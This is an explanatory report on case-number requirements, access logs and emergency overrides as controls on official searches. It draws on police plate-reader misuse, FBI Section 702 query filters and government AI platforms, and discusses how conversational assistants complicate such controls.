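# Case numbers, access logs and emergency override as controls on government AI assistants

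## Three controls on official searches, and what changes with a conversational assistant

Police forces, intelligence agencies and hospitals keep records about millions of people, and they have to let many staff search those records. Some staff look up people without a work reason, such as a former partner or a neighbour. This is official misuse, which occurs when someone with valid access uses a government tool for a purpose outside their duties.

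Agencies rely on three main controls against improper searches. Case-number binding refuses a request unless the user links it to an open case, ticket or file. An access log records who asked for what, when and under which case, and what the system returned, so that someone can check later. Break-the-glass lets a user bypass an access control in an emergency, provided they state a reason and a review follows automatically. All three developed around databases, where users search for a term such as a name, phone number or licence plate. Governments are now giving the same kinds of staff AI assistants that take requests in ordinary sentences, and the controls do not transfer directly to these assistants.

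### Why a login is not enough

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his patrol-car computer to run a licence plate through a law-enforcement database for money. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, his department's policy allowed such searches only for law-enforcement purposes. But he had a working login, and his job entitled him to use the database, so the search went through. Federal prosecutors won a conviction for "exceeding authorized access" under the main US computer-crime statute, and an appeals court upheld it. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). As the legal news site SCOTUSblog explained, Van Buren had lawful access to the plate records, and the prosecution rested on his private purpose in using them.

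Van Buren's case shows the difference between authentication, role-based permission and purpose limitation, which are easily confused. Authentication checks that a person is who they claim to be, usually with a password and a second proof such as a code or a card. Role-based permission determines which records a person in a given job may open. Van Buren passed both checks but broke the purpose limitation, which allows staff to use the data only for certain reasons. A computer can check a password or a job title against facts it already holds, but the reason for a search is in the user's head. An agency can at best demand some evidence of the reason beforehand, or keep a record good enough for a colleague to work it out afterwards.

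### The record systems behind the evidence

Most of what anyone knows about these controls comes from three kinds of record system.

A plate reader is a camera network that records passing licence plates and lets police search past sightings. Flock, the most prominent American seller, has installed more than 120,000 cameras since 2017 and has about 7,000 law-enforcement agencies as customers, according to company figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*. The cameras record some 20 billion scans a month. The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, often to follow girlfriends and ex-wives, and later confirmed more than a dozen other cases. These cases come from reporters and prosecutors. They show how misuse happens but are nearly useless for estimating how common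 it is, since nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to surveil foreigners abroad. Some of those foreigners write to or phone Americans, so the stored data also contains Americans' messages, and the FBI can search it for an American by name, phone number or email address. These searches are unusually well documented because Justice Department lawyers and a special court review them.

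Access is harder to restrict in hospitals, because a clinician may need almost any patient's chart at short notice. Some hospitals therefore keep permissions broad but add a "break-the-glass" check to sensitive charts. The American Medical Association describes this check in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* (an EHR is an electronic health record). Users who are not on the patient's care team must enter additional authentication details and document a specific reason before the chart opens, and security or compliance staff monitor each access. Despite its name, the check applies whether or not there is an emergency. The article corrects the common belief that the federal health privacy rule specifically requires hospitals to put this check on all their employees' charts.

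### What each control can do

Case-number binding prevents only searches with no case attached. In the misuse records that the Post reviewed, some officers frequently looked up cars without giving any detail that linked the search to an investigation. A compulsory field would have forced them to stop or enter something false. An officer with a real open case can still enter its number and search for his ex-wife. Binding can only deter him, because he leaves behind a false statement that he may have to explain.

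Flock introduced the case-number field as an option in July 2025 and announced in 2026 that it would become compulsory. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the Post that he had expected local lawmakers to require the field, but they had not. Agencies do not seem to reliably switch on controls that take up their staff's time.

An access log detects misuse if somebody reads it and deters misuse if staff expect somebody to, but it cannot block an improper search. In Sharonville, Ohio, the police department began auditing its officers' database searches, and the audit flagged 29 plate-reader searches by a lieutenant, Walter Cordes, who had been trying to find someone he knew. He came forward after learning of the flags, WVXU reported in *Sharonville Police officer charged with felony for misusing Flock* (2026), and a grand jury has indicted him on a state computer-misuse charge. The earliest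 search dated from December 2024, so the audit, though successful, came long after the harm began.

Zachary Klein, an officer in Lufkin, Texas, went much further. The local district attorney told USA Today, in *Prolific Flock misuser sent to prison*, that Klein had run more than 25,000 improper Flock searches since July 2024. That averages about thirty a day even if he continued until he was sentenced. He tracked his ex-girlfriend, her relatives and men she had dated. Klein pleaded guilty to 100 felony counts of misuse of official information and received five years in prison. His lawyer stresses that none of the counts concerned stalking or threats.

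Flock records every officer's searches in an audit log, and Langley argues that such cases show the log is working, because the company "found cops that abused their power." He is partly right, because without a log nobody could have counted Klein's searches. But Klein ran 25,000 of them despite the log, so logging is a weak deterrent, at least where officers have no reason to expect anyone to read the log. When Flock's automatic review was optional, only about a third of its customers had turned it on. In some towns the police chief is in charge of the log, and some chiefs have themselves lost their jobs or faced charges over plate-reader misuse.

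Break-the-glass admits anyone with an account who states a reason, because the agency has decided that wrongly shutting out a doctor or an officer in an emergency is worse than wrongly admitting one. It gives up prevention and relies on deterrence, from the extra step and the typed reason, and detection, from a review that the user knows is coming. Both weaken if the prompt appears too often. The medical association objects to hospitals that put it on every employee's chart, mainly because it takes clinicians' time away from patients, and would rather restrict the charts of employees who ask for it. Routine overrides also add to the innocent entries that reviewers have to get through, a problem the association does not emphasize.

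### Misuse by an official and overreach by an agency

Klein ran the searches for his own purposes, and his department had no use for them. Once the facts came out, his superiors sided with the prosecutors. The controls suit this situation because the agency that runs them wants to catch the person misusing the searches.

An agency's mandate is the set of purposes for which the law allows it to act, and an agency can exceed its mandate without any employee pursuing a private end. Suppose a city allows searches of its plate cameras for violent crime and forbids them for immigration enforcement, and the police chief orders immigration searches anyway. The officers open a case, enter its number and get a supervisor's signature. Every search is tied to a case and logged, and a reviewer who works for the chief will find nothing wrong. Improper use that the agency itself approves therefore needs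 other remedies.

A search that isn't agency business is official misuse, even when the head of the agency runs it. A woman in Georgia told the Post about a former boyfriend, a police chief, who searched her license plate hundreds of times and now faces charges of stalking and plate-reader misuse. He was not doing the agency's business, but his position as its head made the misuse harder to address.

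### What a conversational assistant adds

A database query has a fixed form. For example, an officer enters a license plate, and the system returns sightings of that plate and adds a line to the log. With an assistant, the officer writes a free-text prompt that can ask for anything. The software sends the prompt to a language model along with its context, which includes standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files the officer has uploaded. Many systems also use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in a collection of documents that match the prompt and adds them to the context before the model answers. The model may also produce tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as search a database or send an email. The officer can then reply, and the cycle repeats for as many turns as the officer likes.

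Government platforms already have most of these parts. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, offers chat, file uploads, retrieval from user-supplied documents, web search and saved chat histories (*Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, CDO Magazine, 2026). Staff can also use it to build agents, which are assistants set up for particular tasks.

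Each part weakens the link between a request and a record. A detective might ask for a summary of a burglary file, then for a list of everyone named in it, then for whatever the department holds on one witness's sister. The last request may fall outside the burglary case, but the detective never had to open a new search screen, where a database would have asked for a case number. If the assistant answers through a tool call, it writes the database query itself, and the database's log will show that query without the detective's request. If the assistant also connects through a shared account, the log may not show which officer was asking.

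Retrieval adds another difficulty, because an answer can be more sensitive than any of the information used to produce it. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A military organisation gives an assistant its maintenance schedules, supply-chain data, equipment readiness figures and deployment information, all properly protected. Someone asks which units are most likely to face readiness problems over the next 60 days. The answer assesses the organisation's weak points, which no single document did. Lee's company sells security products, so he has a reason to find the problem alarming, but the process he describes is familiar, since analysts have always drawn sensitive conclusions from routine files. An assistant lets someone who is not an analyst do this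 in a minute, with permission for every file involved.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, takes a more relaxed view. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, he is quoted as saying that staff can misuse a web browser too, that policies forbid it, and that AI is "not that different." This seems right for much office work. His own examples were a job description and an annual report to Congress, and a case number would add nothing to either. The comparison is weaker when agencies connect assistants to their internal records, because an ordinary web search does not reach a personnel file or a criminal history.

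### How widely governments use them

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, when about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. By late May 2026 the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users, 57 million prompts and 6.9 million uploaded documents, according to CDO Magazine. That comes to roughly 350,000 prompts a day, far too many for a team of reviewers to read.

The later user counts do not all agree. In June Michael spoke of 1.5 million people using AI "every day". Later that month the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), said over 1.6 million people had used the platform at all. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported a senior official's statement that by September the total was 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using it nearly every day. Michael's "every day" was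 therefore probably imprecise. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly count higher than the 1.7 million total. The users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in, so one of the two figures is out of date or counts something else. Either way, more than half the workforce has tried the platform, and the department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks as well.

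Civilian agencies have USAi, a shared platform that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for the rest of the federal government. The GSA launched it in August 2025 with chat, code generation and document summaries. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and the GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026). Agencies now pay for the platform, which began as a free trial, and the GSA is moving them from small pilots towards operational use, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*. Some agencies also buy assistants directly. A government-wide agreement for ChatGPT runs through 2028, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

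USAi has a login and role-based access, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. It also has a prompt log, an access log that holds the user's free text and the assistant's replies. GSA's *USAi System Rules of Behavior* warn users that authorised staff may monitor and audit everything they enter and receive. The *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, which dates from the free trial, lists what the platform collects: prompts, responses, uploaded documents, web searches, and the times and actions of each user. The list doesn't include a case number or stated purpose, so an administrator who opens the log can see what an employee asked but has to guess why. The platform automatically deletes the agency's logs after a limited period.

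## Deciding which AI requests need a case behind them

An agency that adds a case-number field to its AI assistant has to decide when staff must fill it in. This is rarely an issue with police databases, because almost everyone who opens one is looking up a person. But an employee can use an AI assistant to edit a paragraph and to ask about a suspect in the same window.

The first step is to list, from the assistant's settings, which document collections and databases it can search and under whose account. The list also covers whether users can upload files or search the web, and which actions the assistant can take without a person's approval. These features allow four classes of request: looking up a person in government records, analysing material the user supplies, general drafting and knowledge questions, and taking actions through tools.

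### Four classes of request

The most familiar requests are those that look up a person. The assistant fetches a discrete record, such as a criminal history or the past sightings of a car. An honest search is nearly always part of some documented work, whether a detective's case, a traffic stop with an incident number, or a benefits claim with a file. Misuse can do real harm, as it did when Klein tracked his ex-girlfriend in Texas. Case-number binding, backed by an access log, suits these requests.

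It is harder to decide whether a request needs a case number when users supply the material themselves. A detective might upload a suspect's phone records, which belong to a case, or a spreadsheet of overtime costs, which doesn't. He might also paste in a year of his wife's text messages. The agency doesn't hold those messages, so its database controls won't stop him from using the assistant to find out in seconds whom she writes to late at night. A sensible rule is to require a case number for any request about an identifiable person. For other requests, the prompt log is enough.

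Requests for general drafting and knowledge include writing job descriptions, explaining a statute and helping with a spreadsheet formula. They involve no record to protect and usually no case to cite. An employee could still do harm, such as by asking for help with a threatening letter, but requiring a case number wouldn't prevent this because the employee could enter any number. Logging prompts, with some screening, is the better control.

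The actions an assistant takes through tools range from booking a meeting room to deleting a witness statement. Some touch a record and belong to a case, while others do neither, and the possible harm runs from nuisance to destroyed evidence. The workable rule is to give each action the control it would have if the employee did it by hand, and to require a person to confirm any irreversible action. A tool call that searches a criminal database therefore counts as a record lookup. If a request fits more than one class, the strictest control applies.

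### How a prompt differs from a query

| Feature | Database query | Prompt to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Object searched | One known database, by a term such as a name or plate | Any mix of uploads, internal documents, databases, the web and what the model learned in training |
| Stated purpose | A separate field can demand one | The user may mention one in passing, or not at all |
| Standard of justification | A reviewer can apply a written test to the search term | Often there is no search term to test |
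| Number of turns | One, and a second search makes a second log entry | Any number, and later requests depend on earlier ones |
| What the user can infer without opening a record | Little, beyond whether a record exists | Relationships, habits, likely whereabouts |

The FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data are an example of a detailed standard of justification. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the person running a search must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence and have a specific factual basis for thinking the search is reasonably likely to find some. The search must also be reasonably tailored to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

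All three tests are easiest to apply to a term that somebody chose, such as an email address. If a detective instead asks an assistant which person in a file seems most likely to be lying, he can't give a factual basis for singling out someone he hasn't yet identified. The tailoring test is just as hard to apply, because the assistant may have to read the whole file to answer. A follow-up request such as "And her sister?" contains no name, so a reviewer who sees only that line can't tell who it is about.

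### Two simple rules that fail

An agency could demand a case number for every prompt. Nobody would have to argue about which prompts need one, and users couldn't avoid the requirement by rewording a prompt. But many prompts are presumably ordinary office work with no case behind them. People who need a number to fix a paragraph will find one, probably the same one every time. Mixing these invented numbers with genuine ones would make the case number field less informative for the searches where it matters. Other employees would use a public chatbot on their phones, where the agency has no log.

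The nearest evidence for that prediction comes from an October 2025 review by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans in Section 702 data had fallen by more than 90 percent in a year, and witnesses thought that the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline might be discouraging some colleagues from searching. This account is second-hand, because none of the people who run searches said that they were reluctant themselves. Nobody had analysed the causes of the fall either. FBI agents also had nowhere else to get the data, whereas someone drafting a memo can use other tools, so the burden seems more likely to make that person switch tools than stop the work.

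The opposite policy is to require a case only for record lookups. This covers the most obvious danger and adds little work, and any agency should do at least this much. But it misses both the detective with his wife's messages and an officer who asks an assistant with web search to collect an ex-partner's workplace, gym and holiday plans from public pages, because neither man has opened a government record. In November 2026 more than two dozen advocacy groups warned Congress that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data, as Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reported. The groups were campaigning against surveillance powers and gave no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

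The officer could do the same web search on his ex-partner at home, and a case-number field won't prevent that. The agency can still refuse to provide the tool and the working hours for it, and it gets a log entry if he uses them anyway.

### The FBI filter that nobody counted as a search

The line between a search and something less has already caused trouble in an ordinary database. The FBI's main system for Section 702 data had an "advanced filter function", also called the participants filter, that dated from 2014, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

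An agent first ran a normal search, for example on a foreign target's email address. The filter then showed a drop-down menu of "participants" who had been in touch with targets, with the number of times each one appeared in the results. The agent picked one and read that person's messages. If the agent had typed an American's address into the search box, the rules in force by 2024 would have required a written reason, prior approval and a record for auditors. Choosing the same address from the menu required none of these, because the FBI did not count it as a new query.

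Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division noticed the filter in August 2024, during a review of an FBI field office. They have no access to the system but sometimes watch FBI staff use it. They told the surveillance court, which ordered further reporting that September. In February 2025 the lawyers concluded that picking a participant in the filter ran a new query, using that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off at their direction.

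The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court recorded this conclusion in its opinion of 18 March 2025 but did not rule on the point itself. It approved the programme's procedures. The lawyers had told the court that they lacked the data to judge whether past uses had been proper. Later in 2025 the FBI rebuilt the filter so that each use brought up the standard prompts and left a record. The department accepted the new version, and the FBI turned it back on.

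A year later the court went further, in a ruling of 17 March 2026 that the public knows only through press reports. The New York Times reported that the court had ordered agencies to rebuild their filters, because narrowing results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises press accounts of a second, similar FBI filter, which stayed in use after the first was turned off, and of comparable tools at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. The Brennan Center is a legal institute that wants the FBI to need a warrant for these searches. The Daily Caller News Foundation relayed reports of a flat ban on filtering for specific people, while The American Prospect quoted an order to "re-engineer"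 the tools. Both would be true if agencies may not use the filters until they have rebuilt them.

### Was the filter a loophole?

In April 2026, the oversight board's staff wrote that the filter's privacy risk had probably been minimal because, except in rare circumstances, it showed agents only messages that the first search had already returned. They inferred this from the filter's design, since nobody can count its past uses, and based their analysis on the procedures the court had approved in 2025. The board lacked a quorum and did not vote on the report. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, welcomed the report because the FBI now records and restricts each use of the filter as a separate query.

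Critics argue in Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* that agents were using terms associated with Americans to find Americans' communications, and that each use plainly met the legal definition of a query. The official totals of 5,518 searches for Americans in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025 are therefore incomplete, and the true numbers are unknown. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports a compliance rate of 98.9 percent, but that rate covers only "FBI-identified" queries, so a search the FBI never identified as a query can't lower it.

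The two sides are largely answering different questions. The staff asked what an agent could see, and they are probably right about that. The critics asked whether anyone had to justify picking out an American, and no one had to. The critics' question is the better one for judging a control, because an agent with good grounds to search for a foreign target may have no grounds to read one American's side of the correspondence. The court has described a search for an American as a "further, post-acquisition intrusion" on someone who was never the target.

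The dispute remains open. The law required the ruling to be released by 13 September 2026, but two senators complained in late October that it was still secret. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed, but no outcome is public. Section 702 lapsed in June, but existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In November, Congress was still arguing about how to renew the law.

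### Defining a controlled request

Almost everything an assistant does after its first answer resembles that filter, because the user already has material on the screen and asks for the part about one person. An agency that defines a controlled request as "a search of a database" will miss such requests, as the FBI did.

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that the legal definition should cover any search for an American's information "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved." By the same reasoning, controls on an AI assistant should cover any request that singles out an identifiable person, regardless of where the information comes from or whether the user or the software writes the search. They should also cover requests to change or send that person's records.

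Searches that software runs on its own are easy to overlook. In the same 2025 opinion, the surveillance court considered standing alerts in an FBI system that marked items automatically and may have run queries in doing so. It also questioned an NSA system that could automatically search Section 702 data using identifiers the agency had chosen under a different legal authority. The government said those searches met the standard, but the court found that the evidence did not fully support that claim. An assistant that writes its own database queries will raise the same problem daily.

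Taken literally, such a wide definition would interrupt people constantly. A detective who has given a case number for a file shouldn't have to give it again each time he asks about someone in it. Separating the duty to log from the duty to explain would reduce these interruptions. The system logs every request that singles someone out, carries the case number forward, and asks for a new reason only when the user turns to a new person. Questions about a public figure's published work can go through without a case, but a blanket exemption for public figures would be a mistake, since the FBI's rules treat searches for politicians and journalists as especially sensitive.

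The FBI's experience also suggests two practical steps. One is to let reviewers sit beside users, because the filter left no log entries for an auditor to find. The other is to keep the assistant from accessing personal records until the user asks for them. In 2021 the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default. Its estimated searches for Americans fell from about 853,000 in the year to November 2020 to about 119,000 in the year to November 2022. A new approval rule for large batches of searches was also introduced in 2021, so the drop can't be attributed to the new default alone.

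### Eight requests in one conversation

Suppose a detective is using an AI assistant to work on an open burglary case. The suspect's call records include a woman whom nobody suspects of anything.

| Turn | What the detective asks for | Case needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The legal difference between burglary and theft | No | General knowledge about nobody in particular |
| 2 | A summary of the burglary file | Yes | The assistant opens a government record |
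| 3 | The most frequent contacts in call records he uploads | Yes, the same case | The material identifies people |
| 4 | Only the calls with the woman | Yes, with a reason | He singles out a new person, as with the FBI's filter |
| 5 | Her address and any earlier police reports | Yes | The assistant looks her up in government records |
| 6 | Her workplace and recent posts, from the web | Yes | He is building a profile, although the sources are public |
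| 7 | The evenings when she is probably at home | Yes | The answer is new and sensitive, though no record contains it |
| 8 | An email sending the summary to a prosecutor | Yes, and he confirms it | The information leaves the department |

If the rule covered only record lookups, the assistant would require a case number for the file summary and the address search, but not for the request about her evenings, which a stalker would want most. That request may be innocent, since a detective who wants to interview a witness needs to know when she is home. The burglary case number is genuine, so the system would accept it whether or not his purpose was legitimate. But requiring it would put a reason on record from his first request about her, and a supervisor could compare that reason with what he did next.

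A case-number requirement is also easier to enforce for some of the eight requests than for others. The file summary, the address search, the web search and the email all pass through tools, so ordinary software can refuse to run them without a case number. When he narrows the call records or asks about her evenings, the model might use only text already in the conversation. To catch those requests, the system has to interpret what he means, and it will sometimes be wrong. Agencies can therefore refuse outright any tool call that lacks a case number, but they should be slower to block a request based only on an interpretation. They should at least log that request and ask him for a reason.

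## Checking that a case number is real and fits the search

Software that requires a case number for each search needs a rule for what counts as one. The loosest rule is to accept any text. The strictest is to look up the case in the agency's records management system, the database where it keeps its cases, and check whether the person the user is searching for is listed in that case. An agency can stop at any of six levels of checking, or combine several.

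| Check | What it stops | What still passes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | Searches by people unwilling to type anything | Jokes, gibberish and plausible lies | A few seconds per search |
| Menu of offences | Jokes and gibberish | Any search under a false category | Detail that an honest user would have typed |
| Format check | Text that doesn't look like a case number | An invented number with the right pattern | Time spent finding a forgotten number |
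| Live lookup in the records system | Invented, mistyped and closed case numbers | Any open case in the agency, including a colleague's | A link between two systems, and a fallback for when it breaks |
| User is assigned to the case | Numbers taken from a colleague's case | A private search under the user's own case | Assignment lists that keep up with stand-ins and analysts |
| Person searched for appears in the case | Most private searches under a real case | A target who is already in the file, or whom the user adds to it | False refusals whenever a new name comes up |

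Most of the evidence from plate readers concerns typed reasons and offence menus.

### What officers typed when any text would do

Flock used to let officers search its network after typing either a reason or a case number, according to slides from Flock Safety on the New Mexico legislature's website. The software did not check what they typed. In May 2025 an officer in Goshen searched 6,474 camera networks at once and gave the reason as "idk", short for "I don't know". Alajaji and Maass (2026) reported this in *The High Crime of “LMAO”*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that wants police to get a warrant before searching. In Lake County, Indiana, an officer searched more than 19,000 cameras and gave the reason as "LMAO". More than 30 agencies entered "TBD" in over 6,300 searches, according to IBTimes Australia's *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera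 Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'*. One officer wrote "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone", and others typed random characters.

The joke entries probably come mostly from bored or irritated people doing ordinary work, because an officer who is stalking his ex-wife has good reason to type something dull. Carscoops' *Cops Used ‘LMAO,’ ‘Idk’ And Keyboard Gibberish To Justify License Plate Searches* reports that several departments told EFF the searches were legitimate, and that others blamed frustration with the software. TechRadar's *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'* reports that one department defended an officer who had typed "blah" by saying the technology was too slow for him. But departments have reason to say this whether or not it is true, and nobody can check it from an entry of "blah".

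The entries are also rare. EFF's earlier Flock investigations drew on more than 12 million searches, and 6,300 entries would be about one in 1,900 of a total that size. Nobody knows how many of the reasons that looked more proper were false.

The jokes are better evidence about the people who were supposed to read the log. Staff at the Barberton police department in Ohio gave "LOL" as the reason for numerous searches over more than two years, according to Carscoops. In Columbus, Ohio, an officer who had typed "idiot" in 2023 avoided an inquiry because the department's 90-day limit for starting one had passed, as Jalopnik's *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock And Putting 'LMAO,' 'WEIRD KID,'* and other outlets reported. Apparently no supervisor had acted on the entry before an outside group asked about it.

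Some of the serious reasons are more troubling. In a separate analysis, EFF found that police had used plate readers for job applications. Officers in Little Elm, Texas, ran ten searches across 6,306 networks with "EMPLOYMENT" as the reason, and a Missouri sheriff's office ran six across 2,853. In Buford, Georgia, school police ran more than 375 searches to check whether pupils' families lived in the district. These made up over half of their plate-reader searches between January 2025 and March 2026, and school officials stood by the practice. The officers in these cases seem to have recorded their reasons honestly. The free-text field didn't stop the searches, but it let outsiders discover uses of the cameras that few residents would have expected.

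### From a text box to an offence menu

Flock first tried filtering the text officers typed when they searched. Colwell explained to customers in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that agencies could have certain keywords blocked, so that a search containing one returned nothing from their cameras. Officers soon learned to type "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead, according to ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). The ACLU is a civil-liberties group that campaigns against contracts for these cameras. A keyword filter can only catch someone who states a forbidden purpose, and anyone whose search is refused can type something else.

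In December 2025 Flock put a compulsory menu in front of every search. Officers must choose one or more offences from a list based on the FBI's crime-reporting categories. Thomas (2025), writing for the company in *Offense Type Dropdown*, presented the change as a way to get consistent audits without slowing anyone down. Local administrators can choose which categories the list includes, unless the law requires all of them. If nothing on the list fits, an officer can pick "Other" but must then type a reason. For the remaining categories the typed reason became optional, unless the agency chose to require it.

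EFF objects that the menu makes improper searches easier to hide, because nothing ties the chosen offence to the officer's real purpose. That seems right, since someone who would have typed "idk" now picks "theft", and a reviewer no longer sees the one sign that the search needed a closer look. An officer checking a job applicant has no offence to choose. A scrupulous officer picks "Other" and explains, but one in a hurry picks whatever comes first, and the employment searches that EFF found would then be counted as crime searches.

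The menu lets an agency count its searches by offence and refuse to share its data for some types of investigation, which is impractical with free text. Flock could have kept the written reason alongside it. Fusus, a competing product from the police-equipment company Axon, requires both a category and a written reason, and lets agencies make a case number compulsory, according to Carscoops.

### The case code due by January 2027

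Flock will soon require agencies to use its case-number field, which they can now leave switched off. On 13 August 2026, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that every police search would need a case code by the end of the year, except in emergencies. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, give the deadline as 1 January and report that the code must come from the officers' records management system and tie the search to a specific case.

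The requirement has not yet taken effect across the network. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* (2026) reports that in September Flock's chief legal officer repeated the year-end date in a letter to Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the company. A version of Langley's post dated 11 November still describes the change as upcoming.

Some police departments have adopted or proposed their own requirements. Police in Katy, Texas, made the case number and the reason compulsory for Flock searches in June 2026, according to Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits*. Two months earlier, a grand jury had indicted a former Katy officer for allegedly tracking his ex-wife through Flock. He denies the allegation. Chicago's police department released a draft rule in October that would require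 a case number, an offence type and a detailed reason for each search of an outside network, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago police propose new rules for Flock, license plate readers*.

Langley defends the change by saying that agencies that tried the optional field had "promising" results, though he gave no figures. According to EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), he also said groups such as the ACLU and EFF were right that police should need an active case number.

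An agency can show that a case number is false by checking its own records, which it can't do with a reason like "investigation". The ACLU points out that officers easily got round Flock's earlier demands for a reason, and it wants an independent evaluation before anyone relies on the new one. Its evidence concerns typed reasons and menus, so it doesn't settle whether requiring a case number would work.

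How well the requirement works depends largely on whether anything checks the case number. Langley's post does not explain whether Flock will compare it with the agency's records or only make sure the field isn't empty. If Flock does only the latter, a user who used to type "LMAO" could type "26-00001" and run the same search with a better-looking log entry.

Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against plate-reader surveillance, called the changes "window dressing" in an interview with Rankin and Lauer. He objects that police officers decide whom to search, and he thinks a judge should decide by issuing a warrant. Even perfect verification of case numbers would not meet this objection, because the numbers would still come from the police. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, thought the changes "better than the opposite"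 but wanted judicial checks and continuing democratic debate about the rules.

An agency can tighten its checks before the argument over who should authorise a search is settled. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project said in a Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Flock should have built in the case-number requirement from the start and that the law should require such safeguards everywhere.

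### What a live lookup would take

For a live lookup, the search tool sends the case number to the records management system and waits for a reply, which should at least confirm that the case exists and is open. This seems technically feasible. Mark43, which sells dispatch and records software to police, already feeds live data from both into Flock's platform and lists Scottsdale, Arizona, as a user. A similar connection could also carry a case-number check.

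Maintaining a case-number lookup would cost more than connecting it to the records system. Motorola Solutions sells software that matches police videos to incident numbers, and it includes a screen where staff find videos without a number and match them by hand. The lookup would probably also leave exceptions for staff to resolve, such as a case that a clerk closed too early or a report that hasn't reached the system yet. The agency also has to decide whether to allow searches when the records system is down. Officers will demand a way around the check if it blocks every search, but letting every search through would make the check worth little during the outage.

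However, the lookup could let the officer who couldn't remember his robbery number pick it from a list of his own open cases. That would be quicker than typing the number, and he wouldn't need to invent one.

Case numbers are harder to check when one agency searches another's data, because the case is in the searching agency's records system. Police in Ukiah, California, now require outside agencies to sign an agreement before searching the city's license plate data. Each search must include the officer's name and either a case number or a detailed reason (Coryell, 2026, *Ukiah police cut off most agencies from license plate camera data*). The terms don't give Ukiah a way to look up a case number in the other agency's files. But the other agency must check its own searches at least every 60 days, and Ukiah can cut off its access for misuse.

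An assistant that serves a single agency avoids this problem until someone connects it to a shared network.

To check that a user is assigned to a case, the system also needs a list of the people working on it. These lists are often out of date, for example when a detective covers for a sick colleague, an analyst helps six teams in a week, or a patrol officer takes over at the end of a shift. An agency can assign cases to whole squads to avoid constant refusals, but then everyone in the squad can use everyone else's case numbers.

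### A real number borrowed for a private search

An officer investigating a hit-and-run could enter that case's number to search for his ex-girlfriend's car. The number would have the right format, and the records system would confirm that the case is open and assigned to him. Only a comparison between the car and the case would show that the search was unrelated.

How often this happens is unknown. Flock told Senator Hawley that it keeps no consolidated count of confirmed misuse because its customers decide whether a search was justified, according to TechSpot. One hint that the company takes the problem seriously is its anomaly-detection tool, which looks for an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers, as Kantra (2026) reported. That check would catch an officer who enters whichever number is handy, but not one who uses the hit-and-run number every time.

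Even checking that the person searched for is named in the case file can fail. In September 2026 the police department in Revere, Massachusetts, suspended an officer for using Flock to look up a woman he had a restraining order against, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). If the department had kept a file on that order, it would have included her name, so he could have entered its case number and passed a check on names alone. A check that he was assigned to the case should have stopped him, because no sensible supervisor assigns an officer to a case to which he is a party. An agency that can compare names should therefore also check assignments.

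An easier measure works after the search has been run. The system can record each search in the case file whose number the officer used, where the lead investigator, and perhaps later a prosecutor, will come across it. If the officer borrowed the number, those readers will see the name of someone who isn't working on the case. This deters misuse best when the case is a colleague's, and hardly at all when the officer works on it alone and nobody else will open the file.

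### Work that starts before any case

Some honest searches have no case number because no case exists yet. For example, a caller may be worried about an elderly brother who isn't answering the phone, or someone may anonymously report a car outside a school. The officer has to look into the report to find out whether to open a case.

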